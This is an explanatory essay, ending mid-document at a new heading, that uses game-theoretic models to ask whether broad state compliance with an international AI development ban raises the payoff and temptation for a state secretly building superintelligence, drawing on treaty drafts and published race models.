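# Why widespread compliance with an AI ban raises the payoff to a covert defector

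## What would an AI ban forbid, and what would count as cheating?

An AI ban is an international agreement that forbids developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated level, either for a fixed time (a pause) or indefinitely. Most people who propose one want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before researchers know how to control it. A covert defector is a party that appears to comply with the ban while secretly developing what it forbids. Secret cheating is an old worry in arms control, and it is a greater one for an AI ban. If every other state complies, a covert defector has no rivals and may gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the others can no longer catch up or resist. On this argument, the better the rest of the world complies, the more a covert defector stands to gain.

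How much such a party would have to hide, and from whom, depends on what the ban actually forbids.

### Two proposals

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a full halt that could last decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. Their agreement, drafted in November 2025, limits the arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and have to accept monitoring, and below 10^22 anyone could train freely. People could keep using existing AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025,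 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit.

A cap on computing operations also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would therefore restrict training as well as research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Enforcement focuses mainly on chips, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training thresholds and adds a limit on hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection, and states would have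 120 days to find and move existing clusters. At their rated speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the threshold of 10^24 operations, while ten thousand would need 28 hours. Chips run well below their rated speed in real training, so a state that wanted to cross the threshold within a few months would have to hide a few hundred chips, and one that wanted to go a hundred times past it would have to hide tens of thousands. Under the draft, hiding the chips would itself be a violation, even if no one had trained anything on them.

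The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a looser arrangement. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, describes the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training more capable models, under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Some critics would rather the permitted AI did not advance at all. In the mid-2030s the two governments pause at systems around the level of top human geniuses. They plan to spend about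 ten years using those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want them to be.

The same act can therefore be cheating under one proposal and permitted under the other. Suppose that in 2034 a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in an audited data centre, and the model stays below Plan A's ceiling for that year. The company has complied with Plan A but has used 100 times the compute that MIRI's agreement allows, unless the parties have changed that limit by then. Training the same model in an undeclared warehouse would violate both.

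Research is a more awkward case. MIRI's agreement would ban certain kinds of research outright. Kokotajlo wants new ideas to be "totally transparent to the public", according to a reader who quotes him in the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement. Under that rule, much of the offence would be keeping research secret.

Neither proposal is close to adoption. By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies supported a coordinated slowdown, but President Trump had refused one (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). The United States and China have since set up a dialogue on "super intelligence" that covers model testing and serious incidents, but it includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that no major military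 operation should start without a human involved. They are due to meet next in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Staying out, leaving and cheating

A state that never joins a ban can ignore it without cheating. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and all three built nuclear weapons. People who draft AI treaties expect such holdouts and plan for them openly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would deny non-parties access to AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues would add sanctions and, if those failed, direct disruption of the holdout's project. They want every country to join because they estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company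 caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would probably give them a couple of years before someone else caught up.

A state can also join and then leave. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. Alexander cites this history to argue that the biggest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A is that the deal falls apart. An open exit can wreck a ban, but the other parties know that the restraint is over and can restart their own programmes.

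A cheat, by contrast, stays in the agreement. It files its declarations, admits the inspectors and runs a forbidden project somewhere they do not look. Its rivals keep holding back because they believe everyone else is doing the same. The argument about covert defectors concerns only this kind of non-compliance, although a state could well begin by cheating and then withdraw openly once its lead was so large that revealing it no longer carried a risk.

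Two cases are borderline. The first is a private company that trains a forbidden model without its government's knowledge. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires a government that discovers such a run on its territory to report it and halt it. The company has therefore broken domestic law, but the state becomes a covert defector only if officials arranged the run or found out about it and kept quiet. The second is a hidden project with a harmless purpose, such as training a large medical model. Under the draft, the parties are to presume that any project exceeding the training limits without authorisation aims at superintelligence, so a harmless purpose is no defence.

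### The game between two states

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a compact way to state the argument. Take two states under a ban. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to comply or to race, where racing means developing what the ban forbids. Four outcomes are possible for each state, and a letter stands for how much each outcome is worth to it:

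| | The rival complies | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state complies** | C | S |
| **The state races** | T | R |

T is the payoff from racing alone, C the payoff when both comply, R the payoff when both race, and S the payoff from complying while the rival races. (Textbooks usually write R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, so a reader who has met this table before should take care with the letters.)

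Suppose T is 4, C is 3, R is 2 and S is 1. A state that expects its rival to comply gets 4 by racing and 3 by complying. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by complying. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had complied. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. A game with this ordering, T above C above R above S, is a prisoner's dilemma.

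If the top two payoffs are swapped, so that C is worth 4 and T is worth 3, a state that expects its rival to comply does best by complying (4 against 3). A state that expects its rival to race still does best by racing (2 against 1). Neither choice is dominant now, and the game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both states comply and one in which both race. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to chase a hare alone. A state gains nothing by cheating on a rival it trusts to comply, but it may cheat out of fear that the rival is already cheating.

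In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections must make cheating unattractive to a state that would otherwise prefer it, but in a stag hunt it may be enough to reassure each side that the other is complying. Scher and colleagues partly take the second approach, since a key aim of their agreement is to assure every party that the others have no secret projects. Which game the states are in depends on what their leaders believe about the technology. A leader who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its makers, will prefer mutual compliance to racing alone, but one who thinks the winner will control it safely may well prefer to race alone.

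Real states also differ in how much they would gain from a ban. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's view that China could accept a deal partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Trump has reasoned as the leader of the state in front, telling reporters in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). In the table's terms, C is worth less to the leading state, so the same ban could be a stag hunt for one side and a prisoner's dilemma for the other.

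The table also shows why secrecy matters. A state gets T only while its rival complies. If it races openly, the rival sees this and starts racing too, and both move toward R, though the first mover may keep some head start. A covert defector tries to stay in the T box until its lead becomes decisive. The response window is the time the others have to discover the project and act before then.

### The claim

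The reward for cheating is a state's payoff from racing in secret, which is T if its rival complies and R if the rival races. The temptation to cheat is that payoff minus what the state would get by complying, with the rival's choice held fixed. It is T minus C if the rival complies and R minus S if the rival races. A state deciding whether to cheat should care about the temptation, because even a large reward is no reason to break the ban if complying has a higher payoff.

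Under both proposals, the United States and China, the two leading developers, would do much of the checking themselves. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that governments in that position could probably build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than any outsider.

The claim that compliance feeds cheating therefore comes apart into three, and each could be true or false without the others:

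1. When other states comply with an AI ban, the reward for cheating rises.
2. When other states comply, the temptation to cheat rises.
3. The verifier, meaning the state, coalition or agency that runs the inspections and judges their findings, is the party best placed to cheat.

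## Does compliance by others raise the temptation to cheat, or only the reward?

Compliance by other states raises the reward for cheating in every model discussed below. Its effect on the temptation to cheat is harder to predict, because the payoff from complying also rises when others comply. A covert defector gives up its share of the benefits of a working ban, while a state that joins a race already under way gives up only the payoff from staying out of it. The temptation rises only if the payoff from cheating grows faster than the payoff from complying as more states comply.

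### Five equal states

Suppose that five equally capable states could each try to build superintelligence, and that control over it is worth 1 in total. The states that race split this value equally, or each has an equal chance of taking all of it, which gives the same average. If anyone races, the states that complied get nothing. If nobody races, each state holds a fifth of the influence that control would have brought. Development costs nothing and nothing goes wrong. These are the simplest numbers that express the argument, and they don't come from a published model.

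| Other states racing | Payoff from racing | Payoff from complying | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The reward for cheating, in the second column, rises fivefold from the top row to the bottom. More than half of that increase comes at the last step, when the only remaining rival stops and the reward doubles. Temptation also rises, from 0.20 to 0.80. It is a little lower than the reward in the bottom row because that is the only row where complying yields anything.

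A lone racer is in the same position as the dishonest job applicant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Several equally qualified people apply for one job. If all of them are honest, each has the same small chance. If only one lies, his chances rise "from slim to sure", and if everyone lies, each has the same small chance again. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls the lone liar's move foul dealing, to distinguish it from free riding. A free rider benefits from what others contribute and leaves them roughly as well off as before, while a foul dealer gains by taking something from the people who cooperated. A covert AI project that gained a decisive lead would be foul dealing on a very large scale.

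How much temptation rises depends heavily on the 0.20 in the bottom row. A government might value a world under the ban at far more than a fifth of total control, since it would keep its independence and could go on using existing AI. If it put that world at 0.60, its temptation when everyone else complied would be 0.40, less than the 0.50 when one other state is racing. At 0.90, its temptation would be 0.10, lower than in any other row. The reward would still be 1 in both cases. In this example, then, compliance by others raises temptation a great deal only for a state that sees the ban as a division of power in which it holds a small share.

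With two states, the rival's compliance has no effect on temptation. Each holds half if both comply, so racing alone takes a state from 0.50 to 1. If the rival is racing, joining in takes it from 0 to 0.50. The reward for racing doubles when the rival complies, but the temptation is 0.50 either way. With n states, temptation is 1/n when all the others race and 1 − 1/n when they all comply, and these are equal only when n is 2. The argument is therefore stronger for a middling power in a global ban than for either party to a deal between the United States and China.

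### When the hidden project is small

Every racer in the table makes the same effort, but a covert project has to be small enough to hide. Economists model unequal efforts with a contest function, which converts each side's effort into its chance of winning. According to *Contest Functions*, a 2012 survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, the most widely used one makes that chance depend on the ratio of efforts. Its simplest form is x/(x + X), where x is a state's own effort and X is the combined effort of its rivals. If every racer puts in 1 unit, this reproduces the table's payoffs from racing, which rise from 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20 with four rivals to 1 with none.

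If the hidden project is a tenth of that size, its chance against four full-sized rivals is 0.1/4.1, or about 2.4%. Its chance rises to 9% against one rival and 100% against none. Compliance by the other four multiplies the reward of a full-sized project by 5 and that of the small one by 41.

The extreme case is a state's first unit of effort. The slope of x/(x + X) at x = 0 is 1/X, so if rivals' total effort, X, is 100 units, the first unit raises the state's chance by about one percentage point. As X falls towards zero, the slope grows without limit. The less rivals do, the more a little secret effort is worth to a covert defector.

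It is also a reason to distrust the formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that peace can never be an equilibrium under it. If two sides make no effort and share a prize, either can raise its success from 50% to 100% with any effort, however small, so one of them always will. Hirshleifer considered this a crucial flaw, because rivals sometimes leave each other in peace. He proposed making success depend on the difference between the two efforts, using a logistic (S-shaped) curve, 1/(1 + exp(k(X − x))), where k sets how much a given difference counts. A side that does nothing then keeps some chance of success, and the first unit of effort against an idle rival adds only k/4 to the chance of winning. In his example, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100, so the first unit adds 1 to a side's expected winnings and costs 1. Neither side therefore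 gains by breaking the peace.

The ratio formula has a more obvious problem when the prize is superintelligence, because it implies that a state with 16 hidden chips and no rivals would be certain to win, however hard the technology turned out to be. Jia and colleagues describe a variant that allows for a draw, in which nobody gets the prize; economists have applied it to patent races. The chance of winning becomes x/(s + x + X), where s is a positive constant, which can be read here as the difficulty of the task. If s is 4, the small project's chance rises from 1.2% against four racers to 2.4% against none, so compliance doubles its reward instead of multiplying it by 41. The return on the first unit of effort also cannot exceed 1/s.

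Compliance by others still helps the cheat in this version, but only by removing rivals, and a small project may fail for other reasons. How much a hidden project could achieve while the rest of the world complies depends on its chips, its algorithms and the time it has.

### A test for two states

For two states there is a quick way to tell whether compliance raises temptation. It does when T − C, the temptation against a complying rival, is larger than R − S, the temptation against a racing one. Adding C and S to both sides gives

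T + S > C + R.

Suppose two states face a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing while its rival complies (T), 3 if both comply (C), 2 if both race (R) and 1 for complying while its rival races (S). Racing gains a state 1 whatever its rival does, because T − C and R − S are both 1. If T is 6 instead, T − C rises to 3, so compliance by the rival raises the temptation to race. If T stays at 4 but R is 2.5, R − S rises to 1.5, so compliance lowers the temptation. All three games are prisoner's dilemmas, so knowing that states face one is not enough to tell whether compliance raises temptation. In a stag hunt, compliance always lowers temptation because T − C is negative and R − S is positive, even though the reward for racing may rise.

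The test checks for a property that game theorists call increasing differences. *Supermodularity* (Yildiz, 2024) defines a payoff as having this property if the gain from a higher action never shrinks when another player's action goes up. With complying as the higher action, a game has increasing differences if C + R is at least T + S, which means that one state's compliance never reduces the other's gain from complying. When T + S is larger, each state's compliance reduces the other's gain from complying.

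Textbooks call T the temptation payoff, which makes it easy to confuse the reward for cheating with the temptation to cheat. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a 2024 passage by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on why an arms-control deal would be unstable. He refers to "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead. The incentive is T − C and the fear is R − S. Compliance by others removes the reason for the fear, provided that a state can see that they are complying.

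Experimenters have studied the two separately, often calling them greed and fear. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, varied the payoffs in games played by 1,993 people for money. Greater greed reduced cooperation when the same people played several games with different payoffs, but not detectably when each person played only one. Fear had no systematic effect in either case. Cooperation depended most reliably on how much more mutual cooperation paid than mutual defection (C − R). Students and online workers playing for small sums are weak evidence of how governments behave, but the result is a reason not to judge a ban by T alone.

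The pair gets a total of 2C when both states comply, T + S when one races, and 2R when both race. If the states are equally strong, the test is whether T + S is above the midpoint between 2C and 2R. Any control the racer wins is control its rival loses, so the total changes only through damage, meaning the risk of catastrophe and the resources spent on racing. Compliance therefore raises temptation if one racer does less than half the damage that two would do, and lowers it if one racer does more than half.

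### Why published models disagree

The economist Li Gan models a pause between a leading and a following AI power. In the illustrative case that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through, survival is worth 1 to each state and full control over AI is worth another 4. Each state has half of the control if both pause or both race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 0.1 if neither state races, 0.2 if one does and 0.4 if both do. The four payoffs are then:

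- T = (1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- C = (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- R = (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = (1 − 0.2) × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

When the rival complies instead of racing, the reward rises from 1.0 to 3.2 and the temptation from 0.4 to 0.7. On these numbers compliance does feed cheating. (T is the payoff to a cheat whose rival does not respond in time; Gan treats the response window separately and goes on to work out how much monitoring would make the attempt unprofitable.)

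It would be natural to put the result down to the size of the prize, since control is worth four times as much as survival. But the prize has no influence on the direction. Write Y for the value of survival, Z for the value of control, and p0, p1 and p2 for the chance of catastrophe with no racers, one and two. When the states have equal shares, the formulas for the four payoffs reduce to

(T + S) − (C + R) = (Y + Z/2) × [(p2 − p1) − (p1 − p0)].

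The costs of racing and pausing cancel, and the value of control, Z, remains only as part of a multiplier that is always positive. The sign of the gap between the two temptations therefore depends on the term in square brackets, which compares the risk that the second racer adds with the risk that the first adds. In Gan's example, the first adds 0.1 and the second 0.2, so the gap is 3 × 0.1, or 0.3. Doubling Z to 8 would widen the gap to 0.5 but could not reverse it.

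If the risk with one racer is 0.3 instead of 0.2, T falls to 2.7 and S to 0.5, while C and R stay the same. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the rival's compliance still raises the reward, from 1.0 to 2.7, but it now lowers the temptation, from 0.5 to 0.2. Gan presents the risk figures as illustrative and does not claim to have measured them, so his example shows that compliance can raise the temptation, but not whether it would.

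Six months earlier, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result, arguing that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Its seven authors are philosophers and AI policy researchers, two of them at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that pauses and still wins always keeps control of its AI, while a state that wins by racing keeps control with probability 0.85. Winning and keeping control is worth 1, and losing to a winner that keeps control is worth 0 if the winner takes all. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm K, which may be much larger than the prize.

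Each state's chance of winning follows a logistic curve like Hirshleifer's. If the two states are level and technological uncertainty is 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, which multiplies its odds by about 4.5.

Roussel and colleagues derive how bad losing control must be, relative to how good a safe win would be, for a state to prefer pausing. This ratio, K, must exceed about 1.6 if the state's rival complies and about 8.9 if the rival races. Between those two values, the game is a stag hunt.

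They do not print the four payoffs, but the formula gives them. At a cost of 2, C is 0.50, T is 0.45, R is 0.13 and S is −0.06. When the rival complies instead of racing, the reward more than triples, from 0.13 to 0.45. The temptation falls from 0.19 to −0.05, so a state that was sure of its rival's compliance would lose by cheating. This game is a stag hunt, but the temptation also falls in a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, the reward doubles from 0.28 to 0.57 and the temptation drops from 0.22 to 0.07.

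The disagreement affects what inspections need to do. At a cost of 2 in this model, a state does better by complying if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is complying too, so inspections that only reassure each side might be enough. In Gan's example, no amount of confidence is enough, and a state that became certain that its rival was complying would have more reason to cheat than before.

The same rule about damage explains both results. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a catastrophe, and a racer is equally careless whether or not its rival is racing. The chance of catastrophe is zero if nobody races, 12% if one state does (a 15% risk multiplied by its 82% chance of winning) and 15% if both do. The first racer therefore adds more than four fifths of the danger. When the two states are equal, a lone racer wins more than half the time, so it always adds more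 than half of the risk that two racers would. Compliance by one state therefore cannot raise the other's temptation to cheat in this model, whatever the cost or uncertainty.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, built a model in which the first racer brings all of it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace of development. Exactly one of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking at most tasks. The first country gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, and they pay no more if both do. Their table of expected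 payoffs gives

- T − C = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c
- R − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

A rival's restraint lowers the temptation by c. For instance, if A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.25 and c is 1, then T, C, R and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the rival holds back, the reward rises from 5 to 7, while the temptation falls from 2 to 1. If c were 3, the temptation would fall to −1, and the game would become what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same structure as a stag hunt.

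In their cooperative option, both countries continue towards AGI at a normal pace and one is certain to get there, so it is not a ban. They also acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. By the rule about damage, compliance would raise temptation in their model if two accelerating countries did more than twice the damage of one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes, like the RAND model, that the chance of doom is the same whether one side builds or both do, and there too compliance lowers temptation.

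| Model | Temptation if the rival races | Temptation if the rival complies | Share of damage done by the first racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | 0.40 | 0.70 | 40% |
| Roussel and colleagues, cost of 2 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 82% |
| Abraham and colleagues, with the values above (c = 1) | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The models measure payoffs in different units, so the temptations can be compared only within a row. The last column shows how much the two states' total payoff falls when one starts racing, as a share of the fall when both do. In Gan's model, the fall includes the cost of development as well as the risk.

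### How much of the danger comes from the first racer?

Simple counting supports Roussel and colleagues. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for everyone, a second could not add as much harm. Suppose that each project independently has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first project creates a 20% risk, but the second raises it by only 16 percentage points, to 36%, because in some of the cases where the second fails, the first would already have caused a catastrophe.

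The second racer adds more risk than the first only if competition makes each project more dangerous than it would be alone. That is quite plausible. Roussel and colleagues cite a well-known model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which competitors skimp on safety to win. They leave this effect out of their own model, where a racer's safety stays at 0.85 whatever its rival does. A covert defector with no rivals could take the time to be careful. If it did, a lone cheat would be much less dangerous than an open race, and the pattern of risk would look more like Gan's. But a cheat that expects inspectors to find it may hurry as much as any racer.

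The risk may also depend on which state races, not only on how many do. Gan simulates a leader and a follower six months behind, and assumes that once either finishes, neither poses any further danger. The chance of catastrophe is 27% if both pause for 12 months before resuming, 29% if only the leader pauses, and 80% if neither does. If the leader has no rival and goes at full speed, it is 75%. Nearly all of the danger therefore comes from the leader. A follower that cheated during such a pause would add about two percentage points to the risk, too little to give it much reason to hold back. The payoffs in Gan's game do not reflect this difference, because they put the risk at 0.2 whichever state races alone. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the simulation starts from a scenario chosen for illustration.

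### Unequal shares and more than two states

Dropping the convenient assumption that the two sides are equally strong can shift their incentives in opposite directions. Gan does not work out a case with unequal shares, but his formulas allow for one. In the example used here, the leader has 60% of control and the follower 40%, both in an open race and under a ban that freezes their positions, and all of Gan's other numbers stay the same.

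| | Temptation if the rival races | Temptation if the rival complies |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Follower | 0.16 | 1.06 |

The leader's compliance makes the follower more than six times as inclined to cheat, but the follower's compliance makes the leader less inclined. Under a ban that freezes the existing order, the leader already has most of what it could win. The follower has less, so it has more to gain by overturning that order if the leader is not racing to stop it.

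A ban that produced a tie would change this. The AI Futures Project expects an enforced tie to be part of Plan A's attraction for China. If each state had half the control under the ban, but an open race would still split it 60 to 40, the temptation to cheat on a complying rival would be 0.70 for both. The follower would be less tempted than under a freeze, and the leader about twice as tempted. A negotiator could shift the temptation from one side to the other through the terms of the deal, but could not remove it from both in this example.

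A shared danger deters cheating less when there are more states. Suppose that, among the same five equal states, any racing at all brings a 15% chance of catastrophe, which further racers do not increase. A catastrophe destroys the value of control and costs every state a further 2. This pattern of risk is the most favourable to the view that compliance lowers temptation. Even so, as the number of other racers falls from four to one, a state's temptation rises from 0.17 to 0.43, because the danger already exists and racing only wins the state a share of the prize. When the last rival stops, cheating would create the danger, and temptation drops to 0.35, which is still twice as high as with four rivals racing. The reward rises throughout, from −0.13 to 0.55.

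With two states, temptation would fall from 0.43 to 0.05 under the same assumptions. They do better than five because each has half of the influence to lose under the ban, rather than a fifth. If two states are equal, neither has a reason to cheat on a compliant rival once the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 2.3 times the value of total control. For five, the threshold is about 4.3 times. If governments judge the harm to be between those thresholds, two of them would not be tempted to break a ban, but five would each have a reason to cheat on the other four.

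## Does the danger of the technology deter a secret project?

The payoffs so far assume a lone racer has a good chance of controlling what it builds. Many people who want a ban reject that assumption. They think a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including its makers, so a covert defector would gain nothing, no matter how well the other states complied.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the race to superintelligence is suicide, and they expect any government that understood this to sign a treaty and help enforce it. They note that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. The comparison supports only part of their case, since North Korea did break the rules against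 building the weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares think building a superintelligence is like firing a nuclear weapon, but that belief deters only the governments that share it.

If an AI project by anyone would end in catastrophe, a state's payoff from racing is the same whether or not its rival complies with the ban, so the rival's compliance does not raise the reward for defecting. Fear of a rival's project gives a state no reason to race either, because its own project could not protect it, and the only useful response is to stop the rival's.

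Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* without taking a position on how likely a loss of control is. They start from the belief that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive lead, which is what makes states want to race. A system that could overpower every army would also threaten the state that built it if the state lost control of it. A lead that large implies a sudden jump in capability, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Rivals who noticed the project in advance might attack it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

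In their example, a state gets 10 if both comply (C), 2 if it races alone (T), 1 if both race (R) and 0 if it complies while its rival races (S). When the rival complies instead of racing, the reward for racing doubles from 1 to 2, but the temptation to race, which is that reward minus the payoff from complying, falls from 1 to −8. A state therefore does better by complying if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival is complying too.

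The result depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want above all to survive and do not seek dominance for its own sake. In one of their illustrations, an American government sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% risk that China will build one if America does not. The government builds because it considers Chinese dominance no better than extinction, and 10% is the smaller risk. If inspections lowered the risk of China building one to 5%, the same government would not build. A government that also wanted dominance for its own sake might still do so.

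In *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the danger deters a lone racer less than the title suggests. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone pays 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes. After setting out the catastrophic risks of racing, they lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 but leave the payoff for racing alone at 4. This halves the gain from racing against a racing rival but does not change the gain from cheating on a complying one. They later lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, equal to mutual restraint, because the winner may not get a decisive lead. Their reasons for doubting the lead mostly concern rivals who are close behind. They argue that being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate anyone, while being fifteen steps ahead might be. Rivals who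 honour a ban would fall further behind the longer they honoured it. They could still steal or sabotage a secret model, but only if they knew it existed.

### How dangerous would it have to be?

Somewhere between no danger and certain death there is a level of risk at which a state stops being tempted. Let sole control of superintelligence be worth 1 and subjection to someone else's be worth 0, as in the earlier example with five states. Write b for the value the state puts on a world under the ban, d for the chance that its secret project ends in catastrophe, and K for how much worse a catastrophe would be than subjection. If everyone else complies, nobody finds the project and it either succeeds or ends in catastrophe, the state can expect (1 − d) − dK from cheating. That is more than b when

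d < (1 − b)/(1 + K).

The table gives the risk above which cheating stops being worthwhile.

| Value of the ban to the state (b) | Catastrophe no worse than subjection (K = 0) | K = 2 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 27% | 7% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 13% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 3% | 1% |

Even a small risk of extinction is enough to deter a government that is fairly content under the ban and thinks extinction much worse than defeat. The danger can therefore deter such a government even if it does not share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. But they concede that a state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everybody. At a 5% risk, six of the nine governments in the table would cheat.

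At 20%, three of them still would. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, uses the same figure for the chance that AI destroys humanity in an interview with Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, and attributes it to AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He notes that aviation and the drug industry accept only risks far below 1%. But regulators in those industries don't stand to gain control of the world by accepting more risk, as a government running a secret AI project might.

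### The least worried government

The danger alone can protect a ban only if it deters every state that could break the ban. Suppose each of n such states independently has a small probability q of judging the risk low enough to cheat at some point during the ban. The probability that at least one cheats is then 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Capable states | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
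| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |

The lower rows probably overstate the problem. Few states have the chips and researchers for a serious attempt, and governments read much of the same evidence, so their views tend to change together. But governments are also replaced. Two states that each got a new leader every five years would have eight governments in twenty years. If each government had a 5% chance of being willing to cheat, there would be a 34% chance that at least one was.

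The leader least worried about the technology is the most likely to start a secret project, so the average level of worry is a poor guide to whether anyone will. If leaders' estimates of the risk were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average would be about 50% however many leaders there were, but the lowest estimate would be about 33% among two leaders, 17% among five and 9% among ten. The lowest estimate is also the one most likely to be too low. Governments that overestimate the danger do not start covert projects, so a covert project will tend to be more dangerous than the government running it believes.

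One state may pause while another races even if they agree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues, who leave differing beliefs to future work, describe a situation they call Subversion, in which the leading state pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the weaker one races to overtake it. In their model, if the leader would win an even contest nine times in ten, this happens when losing control is about 1 to 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. Both states face the same catastrophe, but the leader has less to gain by racing, as in the unequal version of Gan's example.

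Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a sceptical leader would probably not test the great powers if their leaders believed that their own lives depended on stopping superintelligence and said plainly that they would act in self-defence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could require military force, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. In this case, however, the coalition deters the cheat, rather than the danger of the technology, and a coalition can act only against a project that it has found. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that this kind of deterrence works only if the states concerned already believe in it, and that there may always be somebody who "doesn't get the word". It also remains an open question whether the other states would carry out the threat.

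### Cheating a little

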